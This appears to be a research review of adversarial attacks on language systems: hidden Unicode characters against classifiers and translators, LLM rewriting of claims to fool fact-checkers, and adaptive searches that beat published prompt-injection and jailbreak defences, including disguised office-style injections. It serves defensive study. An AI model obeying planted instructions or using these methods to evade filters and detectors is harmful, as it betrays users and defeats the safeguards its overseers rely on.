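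All five open-source models in the study were vulnerable to at least three of the four tricks. On an IBM toxicity classifier, look-alikes, reordering and deletion cut performance by up to 75%. The toxicity score of one insult fell from 96.8% to 8.2%, although the text looked exactly the same to a reader. On a Facebook model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, the attacker could obtain a chosen label in up to 80.0% of cases, against about 33% with no attack. Returning only the label, without the model's scores, reduced this to 79.6%, so that precaution would protect a vendor very little. Boucher and colleagues also report that attacks aimed at availability at least doubled a model's response time.

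In one translation example, the team put an invisible character after the first letter of "about" in the sentence "And I think about my father". The French translation then contained the phrase "bout de course", apparently because the model processed "bout", a French word, as a separate piece. The BLEU score for that sentence fell from 100 to 19.3. With five invisible characters, the output was mostly the word "Et" repeated.

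In a direct comparison on the Facebook model, an attacker who could make ten hidden changes was about as effective as five older attacks that use visible misspellings or synonyms. The advantage of hidden changes is that the reader still sees the original text, which removes most of the doubt about whether the altered text means the same thing. Reordered digits are an exception, because it is unclear whether the correct translation should follow the order shown on screen or the order stored in the text.

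### The commercial services

Boucher and colleagues ran the same attacks on Google Translate, Microsoft's translator and Perspective, Google's toxicity detector, and found all three vulnerable. The samples were small, with 20 sentences for each translator and 50 for Perspective, and cost limited the search on the translators to three rounds. Attack texts developed against one translator also damaged the other's output, without anyone having to train a copy of the target model. This was presumably because both services handled unusual characters in similar ways before passing the text to the model.

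In *Fall of Giants*, Pajola and Conti (2021) tested a wider range of products using only invisible characters. They used a free sentiment program to find the negative words in 1,094 hateful tweets, then inserted either one invisible character into each of those words or one between every pair of adjacent letters. The attack used no search or feedback from the target. It affected 11 of 12 services from Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft, eight of them strongly. In one demonstration, Google Translate turned a death threat into the Italian for "I love you".

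Pajola and Conti used a low standard to reach the count of 11, calling a service vulnerable if its results changed at all. Perspective's median toxicity score fell from 0.95 to 0.83 in the worse case, and that of Microsoft's moderation tool from 0.99 to 0.86. A platform that blocks anything above 0.8 would still have caught more than half of these tweets. But the attack was very crude, and a search like Boucher and colleagues' would probably have found more damaging placements.

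Pajola and Conti also trained six small classifiers to find out where the weakness came from. One that processed whole words mislabeled 6.9% of negative tweets as positive before the attack and 37.8% after it, because "hate" with an invisible character inside is no longer a word in its vocabulary. Another processed text letter by letter and discarded any character it did not know. Its error rate fell slightly under the attack, from 5.3% to 3.7%. The weakness was in the step that turns text into numbers, so a claim that a system was secure now had to cover the software around the model. Tests of the model on clean text would never have shown this weakness.

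### Weaknesses that cleaning can close

The most general repair that Boucher and colleagues tried was to make the system read what a person reads. It draws the incoming text as an image, runs optical character recognition (the software that reads scanned pages) on the image, and gives the result to the model. Let $r(x)$ be the image of text $x$, $o$ the recognition program and $f$ the model. If an attacker changes $x$ to $x'$ without changing its appearance, then $r(x') = r(x)$, and so

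$$f(o(r(x'))) = f(o(r(x))).$$

This holds for any model and any attacker, no matter how long the attacker searches. The model can still be wrong, but the hidden change can no longer affect its output.

In a test on 500 attacked sentences for each trick, the repair stopped every attack that used invisible characters, reordering or deletion, and most of those that used look-alikes. The equation fails for look-alikes because two similar letters produce slightly different images, which the recognition program sometimes misreads. The result for look-alikes is probably too favourable, since the team built these attacks against a translator without the repair. An attacker who targeted the recognition program could pick the look-alikes that it misreads most often. This problem does not affect the other three results, because the equation holds for those tricks.

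Image recognition also made mistakes on clean text and lowered translation quality by 6.2%. Simpler filters cost less, but each covers only part of the problem:

| Repair | What it stops | What it leaves | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard invisible characters | Every character on the list | Characters missing from the list | Breaks text that needs them |
| Apply reordering and deletion codes before the model reads the text | Reordering and deletion | Other tricks | Small |
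| Convert look-alikes to their usual form | Every pair in the conversion table | Pairs missing from the table | A very large table, and damage to some real text |
| Read the text from an image | All but some look-alikes | Some look-alikes | 6.2% lower BLEU, plus computing |
| Send a copier misleading translations | Some attacks that would carry over from a copy | Most of them | Slightly worse translations, and 100 candidates per sentence |

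When Pajola and Conti removed the invisible characters from their tweets, the sentiment program's scores returned to what they had been before the attack. Such a filter takes a few lines of code, but someone has to list the characters it should remove. Boucher and colleagues used three invisible characters in their attacks, and Pajola and Conti identified 24. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested 235 control and formatting characters and found 130 that were invisible in a terminal, a text document and a spreadsheet file, but warned that other programs may display them differently. Some invisible characters also have legitimate uses, such as keeping two letters from joining. Look-alike characters are even harder to filter, because a rule that changed every Cyrillic "a" to a Latin one would correct a disguised "paypal"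 but also misspell many Russian words.

A careful developer can solve most of these problems by being thorough, but the weaknesses that Wallace and colleagues found are different. The phrase that broke Systran's translations was an ordinary German word repeated seven times. The model received the same text that a person would see, so cleaning would have found nothing to remove. Systran could have blocked that phrase, but this would have stopped only one exploit without correcting the learned error behind it. Wallace and colleagues suggest that a second language model could reject gibberish, which would stop their gibberish attack in its present form but not one that used grammatical sentences.

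A weakness is closable when the defender can describe in advance everything an attacker could do with it, in terms that ordinary software can check or undo. Invisible characters, reordering and deletion meet this condition. A weakness is only reducible if the harmful inputs have nothing in common except that the model gets them wrong. The developer can then make failures rarer or harder to find, and can test by how much. Look-alike letters fall in between, because whether two letters look the same depends on the font and the reader.

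### Hidden characters since 2021

Boucher and colleagues notified the vendors, and Pajola and Conti informed all four companies whose services they had tested. The attack is now easy to test for because TextAttack, the toolkit by Morris and colleagues, includes it as a ready-made recipe. Researchers have also used the tricks on other kinds of system. *Boosting Big Brother*, by Boucher, Pajola and colleagues, used them to control what Google and Bing returned for particular searches, and *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024) applied all four tricks to program code that people give to GPT models.

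A weakness that developers can fix may stay open for years, and attackers can still deliver the characters that exploit it. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) examined spam filters for text messages and tested whether hidden changes would survive transmission to a phone. Invisible characters and look-alikes arrived intact over SMS and its successor RCS, and the messages looked the same on Android phones and iPhones. Attackers can therefore use these characters outside the laboratory against a filter that does not clean its input.

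Hidden characters can garble a text, and with AI assistants they can also spell out a message. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) tests whether language models follow instructions written in invisible characters and placed in a harmless question. One of its codes uses eight invisible characters for each letter. The other uses one invisible "tag" character for each letter, and earlier work had found that language models receive these characters as distinct tokens. The testers vary how much they tell the model about the code, from nothing to the complete rules. This separates models that can decode the message with help from those that do so unprompted. Unprompted decoding is more dangerous because a real attacker usually cannot explain the code to the victim's assistant.

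An assistant that obeys a message hidden in invisible characters has two weaknesses that need different fixes. A filter that strips those characters closes the hidden channel but leaves the assistant vulnerable to other prompt injections. It would not have stopped the instructions that Greshake and colleagues planted for Bing Chat, because those were written in ordinary letters.

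## Fact-checking systems attacked by a rewriting language model

An automated fact-checker takes a short claim, searches for evidence, compares the claim with what it found, and answers true or false. Recent ones search the web and use a language model for the comparison. Researchers at the University of Texas at San Antonio tried four older attacks on text classifiers, including TextFooler, and none succeeded on more than 3.9% of claims against any recent system. A developer might well have called these systems secure based on that result.

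The same researchers then had a language model rewrite the whole claim, and the success rate rose to between 19.95% and 40.34%. *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (Bethany, Choo and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of the attack, which is a fairly direct test of the Oak Ridge prediction that language models would find weaknesses that older attacks miss. *CAMOUFLAGE* (Bethany and Chiang, 2025) reported the same figures about a year earlier, so the two papers describe one experiment.

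### Ten answers and no scores

The attacker in this threat model can submit a claim and see only the verdict, not confidence scores or the evidence the system retrieved. The attacker gets at most ten submissions per claim, because commercial services charge for each query and limit how many a customer can make. TextFooler, an earlier attack, needed confidence scores and far more queries.

A fact-checker can go wrong by retrieving the wrong evidence or by misreading the right evidence. The attacker sees only the wrong verdict, so they cannot tell which happened. They do know whether the original claim is true, which is realistic because people who deliberately spread a false claim know that it is false. Bethany and colleagues counted both false claims judged true and true claims judged false, though most of the claims they tested were false.

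Two agents carry out the attack, both running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. One rewrites the claim. The other reads the results of each failed attempt and revises the instructions that the rewriting agent works from. Let $x$ be the original claim, $\tilde{x}$ the rewrite, $y^{*}$ the correct verdict and $f$ the fact-checker. The attack succeeds when

$$f(\tilde{x}) \neq y^{*} \quad \text{and} \quad V(x, \tilde{x}) = 1,$$

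where $V$ is 1 only if the rewrite passes all four of these checks:

- Two separate programs, MPNet and BERTScore, compare the rewrite with the original and must score their similarity at 0.61 and 0.77 or higher.
- GPT-4o must judge that the central assertion has not changed.
- The smaller GPT-4o-mini must judge that the text is grammatical and easy to follow.

The paper traces one political claim through three rounds, which can be illustrated with a harmless invented claim that a town's library opened in 1990, when it actually opened in 1985. In the first round, the rewriting agent produces a general remark about the library belonging to the late twentieth century. This omits the year, and its similarity score is too low, so the second agent adds an instruction to keep the date. The next rewrite keeps the date and changes only the word order. It passes every check, but the fact-checker finds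 a history of the library and correctly returns "false". The second agent identifies the plain restatement as too easy to check and adds an instruction to write a longer, less direct sentence. In the third round, the rewrite embeds the date in a formal sentence that attributes it to local accounts. It passes the checks, the fact-checker returns "true", and the attack stops.

If nothing has worked after five rounds, the program also makes the rewriting agent's word choices more random. A full attack costs about 30 to 50 cents per claim and takes 45 to 90 seconds.

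### What the attack achieved

Bethany and colleagues used 500 claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated. They calculated the attack's success rate against each system only over the claims that the system had labelled correctly before the attack. The 19.95% success rate against Perplexity is therefore about 86 claims out of 431.

| System | Accuracy before the attack | Best older attack | Rewriting with fixed instructions | Rewriting with revised instructions |
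|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 86.2% | 1.16% | 14.55% | 19.95% |
| ICL | 71.2% | 3.90% | 20.11% | 30.35% |
| Verifact | 82.4% | 2.18% | 35.92% | 40.34% |
| ClaimBuster | 61.0% | 26.56% | 95.02% | 97.02% |

The rewriting agent accounts for most of the effect. It had ten tries per claim even with fixed instructions, so the difference between the last two columns is the gain from learning from failure, beyond repetition alone. Learning from failure added 10 percentage points against ICL, about 5 against Perplexity, 4 against Verifact and 2 against ClaimBuster. Bethany and colleagues conclude that the second agent helps most against the most robust systems. This is only roughly right, because Perplexity was the hardest to fool and the gain against it was about half that against ICL.

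With ten tries per claim, an attack can also succeed by chance. If a fact-checker gave a random wrong answer to 1% of submissions, it would get about 10% of claims wrong at least once in ten tries, since $1 - 0.99^{10} \approx 0.096$. A control would be to submit each original claim ten times unchanged, but neither paper reports one. The older attacks had almost no success against Perplexity, which suggests its random errors were rare, although those attacks may have submitted fewer texts per claim.

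The 97% for ClaimBuster should be read differently from the other figures because it includes many replies that there was not enough information, which the researchers counted as wrong answers. ClaimBuster, one of the earliest automated fact-checkers, looks for evidence by matching words, and it often gave this reply when it found no match. The reply is of little use to an attacker who wants a false claim certified as true, but it would be enough to get the claim through on a platform that publishes anything the checker cannot refute.

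Only two of the four targets were publicly available at the time. Perplexity's Sonar is a commercial model with live web search, and the researchers used its fastest and cheapest version. ClaimBuster was a public service run by a university laboratory. The researchers rebuilt the other two from published designs, with some changes. Their Verifact used GPT-4o-mini to save money, and their ICL searched Google instead of the original's own database. The 40.34% at the top of the range therefore comes from a research prototype, while the figure for the one commercial product is 19.95%.

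### A fairer comparison with older attacks

The older attacks were at a serious disadvantage because they need a model's confidence scores, which none of the four services provided. The researchers instead ran them on a surrogate model, a RoBERTa classifier trained on political statements, and submitted the results to the real systems. The surrogate has no search stage, so attacks developed on it could not be tuned to confuse one. Bethany and Chiang concede that this was "not an entirely fair comparison".

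The version with fixed instructions had the same advantage in access, because it also submitted its rewrites directly to the target. Bethany and colleagues argue that this version settles the matter because it beat the older attacks without any optimisation, but a better test would give both kinds of attack the same access. Word-level attacks that need only the final label have existed since 2021, and the paper cites several, but the researchers did not run any. Those attacks might well have failed within ten queries.

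In an independent study, *DECEIVE-AFC*, Ou, Chen and colleagues (2026) also used GPT-4o agents to rewrite claims, but they developed every rewrite on a surrogate fact-checker with web search before trying it on three other systems. The attack succeeded on 19.5% of claims against HiSS, 18.8% against LEMMA and 31.4% against DEFAME, all research systems. Misspellings, look-alike letters and similar tricks succeeded on at most 12.1%. So rewriting keeps much of its effectiveness without any feedback from the target. A gap in the evidence remains, because the study compared rewriting with fairly crude character changes and not with a word-level attack optimised on the same surrogate.

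Rewriting over several rounds also works against content moderation, where the system has no evidence to retrieve. In *EvoHarmBench* (2026), it got readable harmful text past leading language models in 80.3% of cases on average, and past smaller open models in 91.2%. The paper concludes that single-attempt tests substantially underestimate the weakness.

Researchers were using language models against fact-checkers before these studies. The survey *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) reports that researchers used GPT-2 in 2019 to blend facts from several sources into misleading claims, and that later work turned formal claims into casual speech. The studies from 2025 and 2026 therefore show that a known kind of weakness persists in much more capable systems, though the older attacks had made it look nearly closed.

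### Whether the rewrites kept their meaning

Software judged whether each successful rewrite still meant the same as the original. Three graduate students helped set the similarity thresholds by rating 200 pairs of claims and trial rewrites. They agreed perfectly on whether the text was coherent but less well on whether the meaning had stayed the same, with a kappa of 0.61 (where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The researchers chose thresholds at which the combined checks accepted no rewrite that the students had rejected. Because they chose the thresholds using those same 200 pairs, this result is weak evidence of how well the checks would work on new rewrites.

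No person rated the rewrites that actually fooled the systems, as Bethany and colleagues acknowledge. This matters because a rewrite that has changed the claim is much more likely to change the verdict. Suppose that 5% of the rewrites that pass the checks have altered the meaning, and that 90% of these get a different verdict, compared with 10% of the faithful ones. Then

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.9}{0.05 \times 0.9 + 0.95 \times 0.1} \approx 0.32,$$

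so about a third of the apparent successes would be false, even though the checks were right 95% of the time.

The successful rewrites often contain "might", "reportedly" and "potentially", which adds to the doubt. These words weaken a claim, since saying that something might happen is weaker than saying that it will, but Bethany and colleagues treat them as a matter of style. In the library example, it could be true that local accounts give 1990 as the opening year, so "true" would be a defensible answer from a fact-checker.

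Cen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AtomEval*, measured how large this problem can be. They had two language models, GPT-4.1 and the smaller Mistral-7B, rewrite 400 false claims in five different ways, then tested the results on two fact-checking models that always received the correct evidence. Their program splits each original claim into a subject, a relation, an object and any details that affect its truth, such as dates or negations. A rewrite counts as valid only if a reader could still recover all of these from it. If $H$ is 1 for a valid rewrite and 0 otherwise, the success rate over $N$ claims becomes

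$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[f(\tilde{x}_i) \neq y_i] \cdot H(x_i, \tilde{x}_i).$$

In one example, a false claim dated the film *Reign Over Me* to 2010. Mistral-7B's rewrite corrected the year to 2007, yet it counted as a successful attack under the usual method.

The gap between all rewrites and valid ones was largest when Mistral-7B was told to leave out details. Its rewrites changed the verdict on 78.40% of claims, but only 0.27% of claims (one of 375) had a valid rewrite that did so. At the other extreme, when GPT-4.1 rewrote claims into more complex statements, counting only valid rewrites lowered the success rate against the BERT-based model from 57.10% to 51.66%. The error from counting invalid rewrites therefore depends heavily on which model writes and what it is told to do.

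Similarity scores caught few of these failures. When GPT-4.1 left out details, it changed 41.07% of verdicts. A similarity threshold of 0.65 reduced this only to 40.27%, while checking individual details reduced it to 2.13%. Judging each rewrite as a whole was also unreliable. When Cen and colleagues removed the step that splits claims into parts, human annotators rejected about 40% of the rewrites that the program accepted. With that step included, they still rejected 19%.

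These percentages do not transfer directly to the Texas experiment, which used a different rewriting model and combined several checks. It is somewhat reassuring that Ou and colleagues still found success rates of about 19% to 31% after having people review borderline rewrites. However, their final standard only required that the rewrite not contradict the original, which a vaguer claim can easily meet. When they ran the attack without the program that checks for changes of meaning, their surrogate gave slightly more wrong verdicts (43.3% compared with 42.1%), but the share of claims with a valid success fell from 36.6% to 23.1%. An attack that optimises only for a wrong verdict will often change the meaning of the claim.

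### Failures between search and comparison

Bethany and colleagues found four patterns in the rewrites that worked:

- Hedging. Words such as "reportedly" make a claim less definite, which may make it harder to match with definite evidence.
- Added length. The average claim grew from 103 characters to between 132 and 159, which may hide the important words from the search.
- Harder language. On a standard scale of reading ease, the text went from roughly the level of a 13-year-old to that of a college student. The evidence is usually simpler, so the comparison may suffer.
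- New sentence structure. The rewrites rearranged clauses as well as replacing words, which may defeat a search that relies on familiar patterns.

The researchers say they did not test which pattern caused which failure. They also compared the successful rewrites with the original claims, not with the failed rewrites. If GPT-4o tends to write long, formal and hedged sentences whenever it rewrites a claim, the failed rewrites would show the same four patterns.

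They also link a system's resistance to how it searches, how tightly it joins search and comparison, and how accurate it is before the attack. This is a guess, because the four systems differ in many ways at once. The link to accuracy does not fit the results, since ICL started out less accurate than Verifact but was harder to fool.

Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems*, provide better evidence on where the failures occur, because they tested search and comparison separately. They had a language model rewrite claims using propaganda techniques, such as slogans or appeals to popularity. To test comparison, they gave the fact-checking model the correct evidence and measured how often a false claim still passed as true. To test search, they measured how much recall (the share of the relevant Wikipedia pages that appeared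 among the first five results) fell, using one search program that matches words and another that matches meanings.

| Technique | False claims that passed despite correct evidence | Fall in recall, word matching | Fall in recall, meaning matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obfuscation (vague wording) | 27% | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| Repetition | 17.3% | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Slogan | 12.3% | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Appeal to values | 7.9% | 0.29 | 0.17 |

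Repetition hardly affects the search because it adds no new words to the claim, but it often misleads the comparison. Vague wording harms both. For example, one rewrite changed "50 days" to "approximately one and a half months", which removed a number the search could have matched and left less for the evidence to contradict. A developer who tested only the comparison model with perfect evidence would miss the damage to the search, while improving only the search would leave the comparison vulnerable.

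Attackers succeed far more often when they can choose among rewrites of each claim. When the main model was given correct evidence on one dataset, a randomly chosen technique got 7.0% of false claims past it. An attacker who could use the model's scores to pick the most effective of 15 versions of each claim got 75.9% past it. Leite and colleagues had people label 690 of the rewrites as true or false from the evidence, without seeing the original claim, and dropped eight techniques that changed the label too often. This check shows that false claims usually stayed false, but it doesn't show that they kept their meaning.

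The link between search and comparison may also explain part of the Texas results. Ou and colleagues noticed that their surrogate often did well because its web search found a published fact-check of the same claim, with the verdict included. Bethany and colleagues used statements from PolitiFact, whose verdicts are also on the web. A system that finds the verdict only has to copy it. If a rewrite stops the search from finding that page, the system has to assess the claim itself, and its earlier accuracy may have depended little on its ability to do so.

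### Simplifying the claim first

Because the successful rewrites were hard to read, Bethany and colleagues had GPT-4o restate every claim in plain language before it reached the fact-checker. The attack's success rate on ICL fell from 30.35% to 10.57%, the 65.18% reduction that both papers emphasise. It fell by about half on Verifact and Perplexity, to 20.77% and 10.43%, but was still 58.28% on ClaimBuster.

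Bethany and Chiang state that they applied the defence to rewrites that had already succeeded against the undefended systems. The attacker therefore had no chance to respond to it. If $g$ is the simplifier, the defended system is $f(g(x))$, and a real attacker would submit claims to that system and receive ten verdicts. The second agent could then look for wording that stays misleading after simplification. Some of the measured reduction may also come from chance, since a rewrite that succeeded once through a random error would often fail on a second try even without the defence.

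Unlike the image-reading repair for hidden characters, this defence has no guarantee, because GPT-4o may simplify a claim and its rewrite to different sentences. GPT-4o is also instructed to remove ambiguous qualifiers, so it could turn an accurate statement that a drug may help some patients into a false statement that it helps. Neither paper reports how the simplifier affects accuracy on ordinary claims.

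Ou and colleagues suggest training fact-checking systems on rewritten claims, and checking the search queries and the evidence before the system reaches a verdict. They tested neither suggestion, though the second fits the failures that Leite and colleagues measured.

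## Twelve published defences retested with stronger attacks

Bethany and colleagues tested their plain-language defence only against rewrites that an attacker had developed without it. By contrast, Nasr and colleagues fitted their attacks to each of twelve other published defences, ten meant to stop prompt injection and two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, meant to stop jailbreaks. Most of the developers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but the fitted attacks had success rates above 90% against most of the defences. Against Circuit Breakers, they succeeded on every harmful request the team tried.

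The 14 authors include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and their paper appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2026.

### Why a fixed list of attacks misleads

Defences for image classifiers had already failed similar retests. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial images. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven worked mainly by disrupting the gradients that attack programs rely on.

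Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to one of a few brightness levels before the image reaches the classifier. A tiny change to a pixel then usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero and the attack program has no direction to follow. Images that fool the classifier still exist, but the program can no longer find them. Athalye and colleagues calculated the gradient using a smooth approximation of such steps, and their attacks broke six of the seven defences completely and the other partly.

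A developer can make this mistake in good faith. They collect the known attacks, adjust the defence until those attacks fail, and report the result. Because the defence was fitted to those attacks, their low success rate is weak evidence that it will stop others.

The problem is worse for language models. Image researchers eventually had standard attack programs that optimise against any given defence. But Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *AgentDojo* that prompt injections were mostly generic texts, not tailored to any particular model.

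### The AgentDojo test bed

AgentDojo is the test suite that NIST used to test Claude, and Nasr and colleagues ran eight of the twelve defences on it. Its first version has 97 ordinary tasks for the agent and 27 tasks that an attacker might want done. Within each of the four simulated workplaces, every ordinary task meets every attacker's task, which gives

$$40 \times 6 + 21 \times 5 + 20 \times 7 + 16 \times 9 = 629$$

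test cases for the office, Slack, travel and banking settings.

Each workplace holds data, such as an inbox and a calendar, that the agent reads and changes through tools. The planted text goes where an outsider could plausibly write, such as the body of an email, and where the agent will read it during its ordinary task. When the agent has finished, code checks the workplace to see whether the attacker's email went out or the money moved. Debenedetti and colleagues did not want a language model to judge this, because text that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

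AgentDojo came with a ready-made attack, a message that presents the attacker's task as something important to do before the user's request. Against OpenAI's GPT-4o, the attack succeeded in 47.7% of cases when it named both the model and the user correctly, 45.8% when it used no names, and about 23% when it got either name wrong. A small detail can therefore halve the success rate of a fixed message, and a low rate may mean only that some detail of the message did not suit the model.

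Debenedetti and colleagues wrote that a static benchmark would be of limited use, and they meant others to add stronger attacks to AgentDojo. Several developers instead reported their defences' results against the attacks that came with it. By June 2026, AgentDojo had grown to more than 900 combinations of tasks, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). Adding tasks broadens the test without making the planted text more persuasive.

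### Four kinds of attacker

Nasr and colleagues attacked the defences with gradients, reinforcement learning, search and people. All four follow the loop of proposing, scoring, selecting and updating, and they differ in who or what does each job:

| Attack | What proposes the text | What scores it | What changes between rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | A program that swaps tokens | The target model's internal loss | The text |
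| Reinforcement learning | A language model without safety training | The target's output, and how likely the target was to produce the attacker's chosen text | The attacking model's parameters |
| Search | Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | A second language model, which gives 1 to 10 points | A pool of earlier texts |
| People | Contestants | The agent's visible steps and the test's verdict | The contestant's ideas |

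Nasr and colleagues used gradients only against RPO. In the reinforcement-learning attack, the attacking model got five consecutive tries at each target and received the response and score after each one. It went through 32 such sessions per target, and training used the scores from all of them. They also gave this model the methods section of the paper that described the defence.

The search attack starts with a pool of texts and asks Gemini for eight new versions at a time. It groups the texts by length and by how unusual they are, and keeps the best one in each group so that one early success does not displace other ideas. A second model gives each text points, because a plain verdict of success or failure would not guide the search until a text succeeded. A text that gets the agent to open the attacker's link but not send the data scores higher than one the agent ignores, and the search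 can build on it. Each search could use up to 800 queries.

A bad scoring rule can invalidate these tests. Against one defence, the attacking model raised its score by repeating a string many times, because language models tend to echo repeated text. The high score was not evidence about the defence, and Nasr and colleagues warn that testers have to read the attacks as well as count them. People designed the loop in all four cases, though researchers have since had AI agents design such loops too.

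### Instructions that mark untrusted text

The search attack gave these results on 80 AgentDojo cases with two agents, one running on Gemini 2.5 Pro and the other on OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini. "Fixed" is the success rate of AgentDojo's ready-made message, and "search" is the share of cases in which the search found a text that worked. The first column of figures is the share of ordinary tasks that the Gemini agent completed without an attack.

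| Defence | Tasks completed (Gemini) | Fixed (Gemini) | Search (Gemini) | Fixed (GPT-5 Mini) | Search (GPT-5 Mini) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (marks untrusted text) | 75% | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Repeating the user's request | 73% | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI (detector) | 39% | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 72% | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
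| Model Armor (detector) | 59% | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| PIGuard (detector) | 39% | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON (hidden check) | 58% | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed message never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence. A developer who used it to test a new defence on this model would have measured a 0% attack success rate and might have credited the defence, although the search succeeded in 75% of cases.

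Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, described Microsoft's spotlighting, the best-known defence of the first kind. It changes untrusted text so that the model can tell where it came from, and instructs the model not to obey anything in that text. The simplest version puts special symbols before and after the text. A second, datamarking, puts a symbol between the words, and a third encodes the whole text in a scheme that capable models can read, such as base64.

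In the original tests, attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo succeeded about half the time when it summarised documents. Datamarking cut the success rate to 3.1% and encoding cut it to zero. But every attack in the collection of 1,000 documents was a variation on one simple request to forget the model's instructions and reply with a single keyword. Hines and colleagues advised against the version that puts symbols at either end of the document, because an attacker who learned the symbols could insert them too.

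In the retest, Spotlighting gave the Gemini agent almost no protection, even against the fixed message. Among the models that the fixed message could fool at all, its lowest success rate against Spotlighting was 1%, but that was on a version of Meta's Llama that its developers had already trained to resist prompt injection. The search succeeded on that same model in 99% of cases.

Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) offers an explanation. It tested a defence that inserts a marker after every eight characters of an email, and found that the markers worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of the phrases that trigger an injection. If so, they make the model worse at recognising certain phrases without making it treat the email as untrusted, and an attacker can look for other phrases.

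Nasr and colleagues conclude that defences of this kind give no more protection than having none. That fits the results for Gemini and Llama but not for GPT-5 Mini, where Spotlighting reduced successful searches from 75% to 47%, too large a difference to put down to chance on 80 cases. Nasr and colleagues expect a bigger search budget to close the gap, which is plausible but untested. AgentDojo's built-in version of Spotlighting puts symbols at either end of the untrusted text rather than encoding it, so the retest probably does not settle how well encoding would hold up.

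Repeating the user's request after every tool call, often called sandwiching, did about as badly. Debenedetti and colleagues had warned in 2024 that the method worked against their own attack message but was unlikely to stop an attacker who planned for it.

### Training on known attacks

Instead of adding instructions, a developer can train the model to ignore planted ones. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, did this with two versions of Llama. Each training example pairs a request with a text that contains a stray instruction. For example, the user asks for a summary of a hotel review, and the review ends by asking for the capital of Peru. The model sees a good answer $y_w$, which summarises the review, and a bad answer $y_l$, which names Lima. For any answer $y$ to the whole input $x$, let

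$$r(y) = \ln \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model in training gives to the answer, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability that the original model gave it. Training then minimises

$$\ln\left(1 + e^{-\beta\,(r(y_w) - r(y_l))}\right),$$

where $\beta$ sets how strongly the difference counts. The loss falls as the good answer becomes more likely, relative to the original model, and the bad one less likely.

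SecAlign, an earlier version of the method, always put the stray instruction at the end of the text. Chen and colleagues found that models trained this way learned the shortcut of ignoring whatever instruction came last. In AgentDojo the last instruction was often the user's own request, so the agent would return nothing. Putting about half of the stray instructions at the beginning raised the larger model's completion rate on ordinary AgentDojo tasks from 15.5% to 84.5%.

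Training the model cut the success rate of AgentDojo's ready-made attacks from 14.7% to 1.9%. Chen and colleagues also tested it with GCG, a gradient attack that tunes a suffix. The search by Nasr and colleagues still succeeded in 96% of cases. Testing with an adaptive attack was not enough, because GCG is a weak one for text.

The training made the model harder to attack. The median number of queries before the first success rose from 14 for the ordinary Llama model to 37, which is still very few.

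The reinforcement-learning attack beat StruQ, an older defence that also trains a model to keep instructions and data apart, in every case that Nasr and colleagues tested. Most of the attacks that beat the trained models imitated messages from the system's developer. The models had learned to reject the kinds of stray instruction that appeared in training, but these attacks took a different form.

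Nasr and colleagues note that training gave image classifiers real protection only when the developer searched for the worst attack again at every step. *SecAlign* (2024) had suggested adding this repeated search to training against prompt injection, and warned in its conclusion that its method was not a complete solution. Chen and colleagues likewise call Meta-SecAlign an initial step. The developers' claims were thus more modest than the figure of 1.9% suggests on its own.

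### Detectors

A detector is a separate program that reads incoming text and blocks anything it classifies as an attack. Protect AI, PromptGuard and PIGuard are small classifiers built on BERT or a related model. Their developers trained them on harmless text and known attacks. Model Armor is a Google product whose design is not public.

The search had access to each detector's verdict and confidence, and it got past three of the four in at least 90% of cases on Gemini. Many of the texts that got through looked like routine office messages, such as a note that company policy requires a certain file to be deleted after a meeting is moved. Such a note isn't suspicious by itself. Whether it is an attack depends on who wrote it and what the user asked for, and the detector is given neither piece of information. A stricter detector would catch more of these notes but would also block real ones.

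PIGuard held out best, at 71%, but the Gemini agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with it, down from 74%. Some of PIGuard's resistance may therefore come from blocking a lot of input, whether harmful or not. Nasr and colleagues doubt that it would hold up as well if it were tuned to an acceptable rate of false alarms. Protect AI reduced task completion just as much and stopped far fewer attacks. PromptGuard stopped almost no attacks but barely affected ordinary tasks, which does not quite fit the team's remark that all the detectors substantially harmed the agent's work.

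### Hidden checks

Two defences depend on information the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel gives a detector model a secret word and tells it to repeat the word while ignoring the text under inspection. If the model fails to repeat the word, the text has presumably hijacked it, so the system rejects the text. The developers trained the detector against optimised attacks and reported that it missed almost none.

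Nasr and colleagues tested Data Sentinel on two jobs, judging the mood of a text and spotting spam, and tried to make the system do one when its user had asked for the other. Their reinforcement-learning attack got the system to do the wrong job with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence. The winning text redefined the user's task so that the attacker's job appeared to be the proper way of doing it, rather than instructing the model to drop the task.

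This attack made no progress at the start of training. Midway through, it found a few texts that partly worked and quickly improved them. A tester who stopped early would have reached the same result as the developers.

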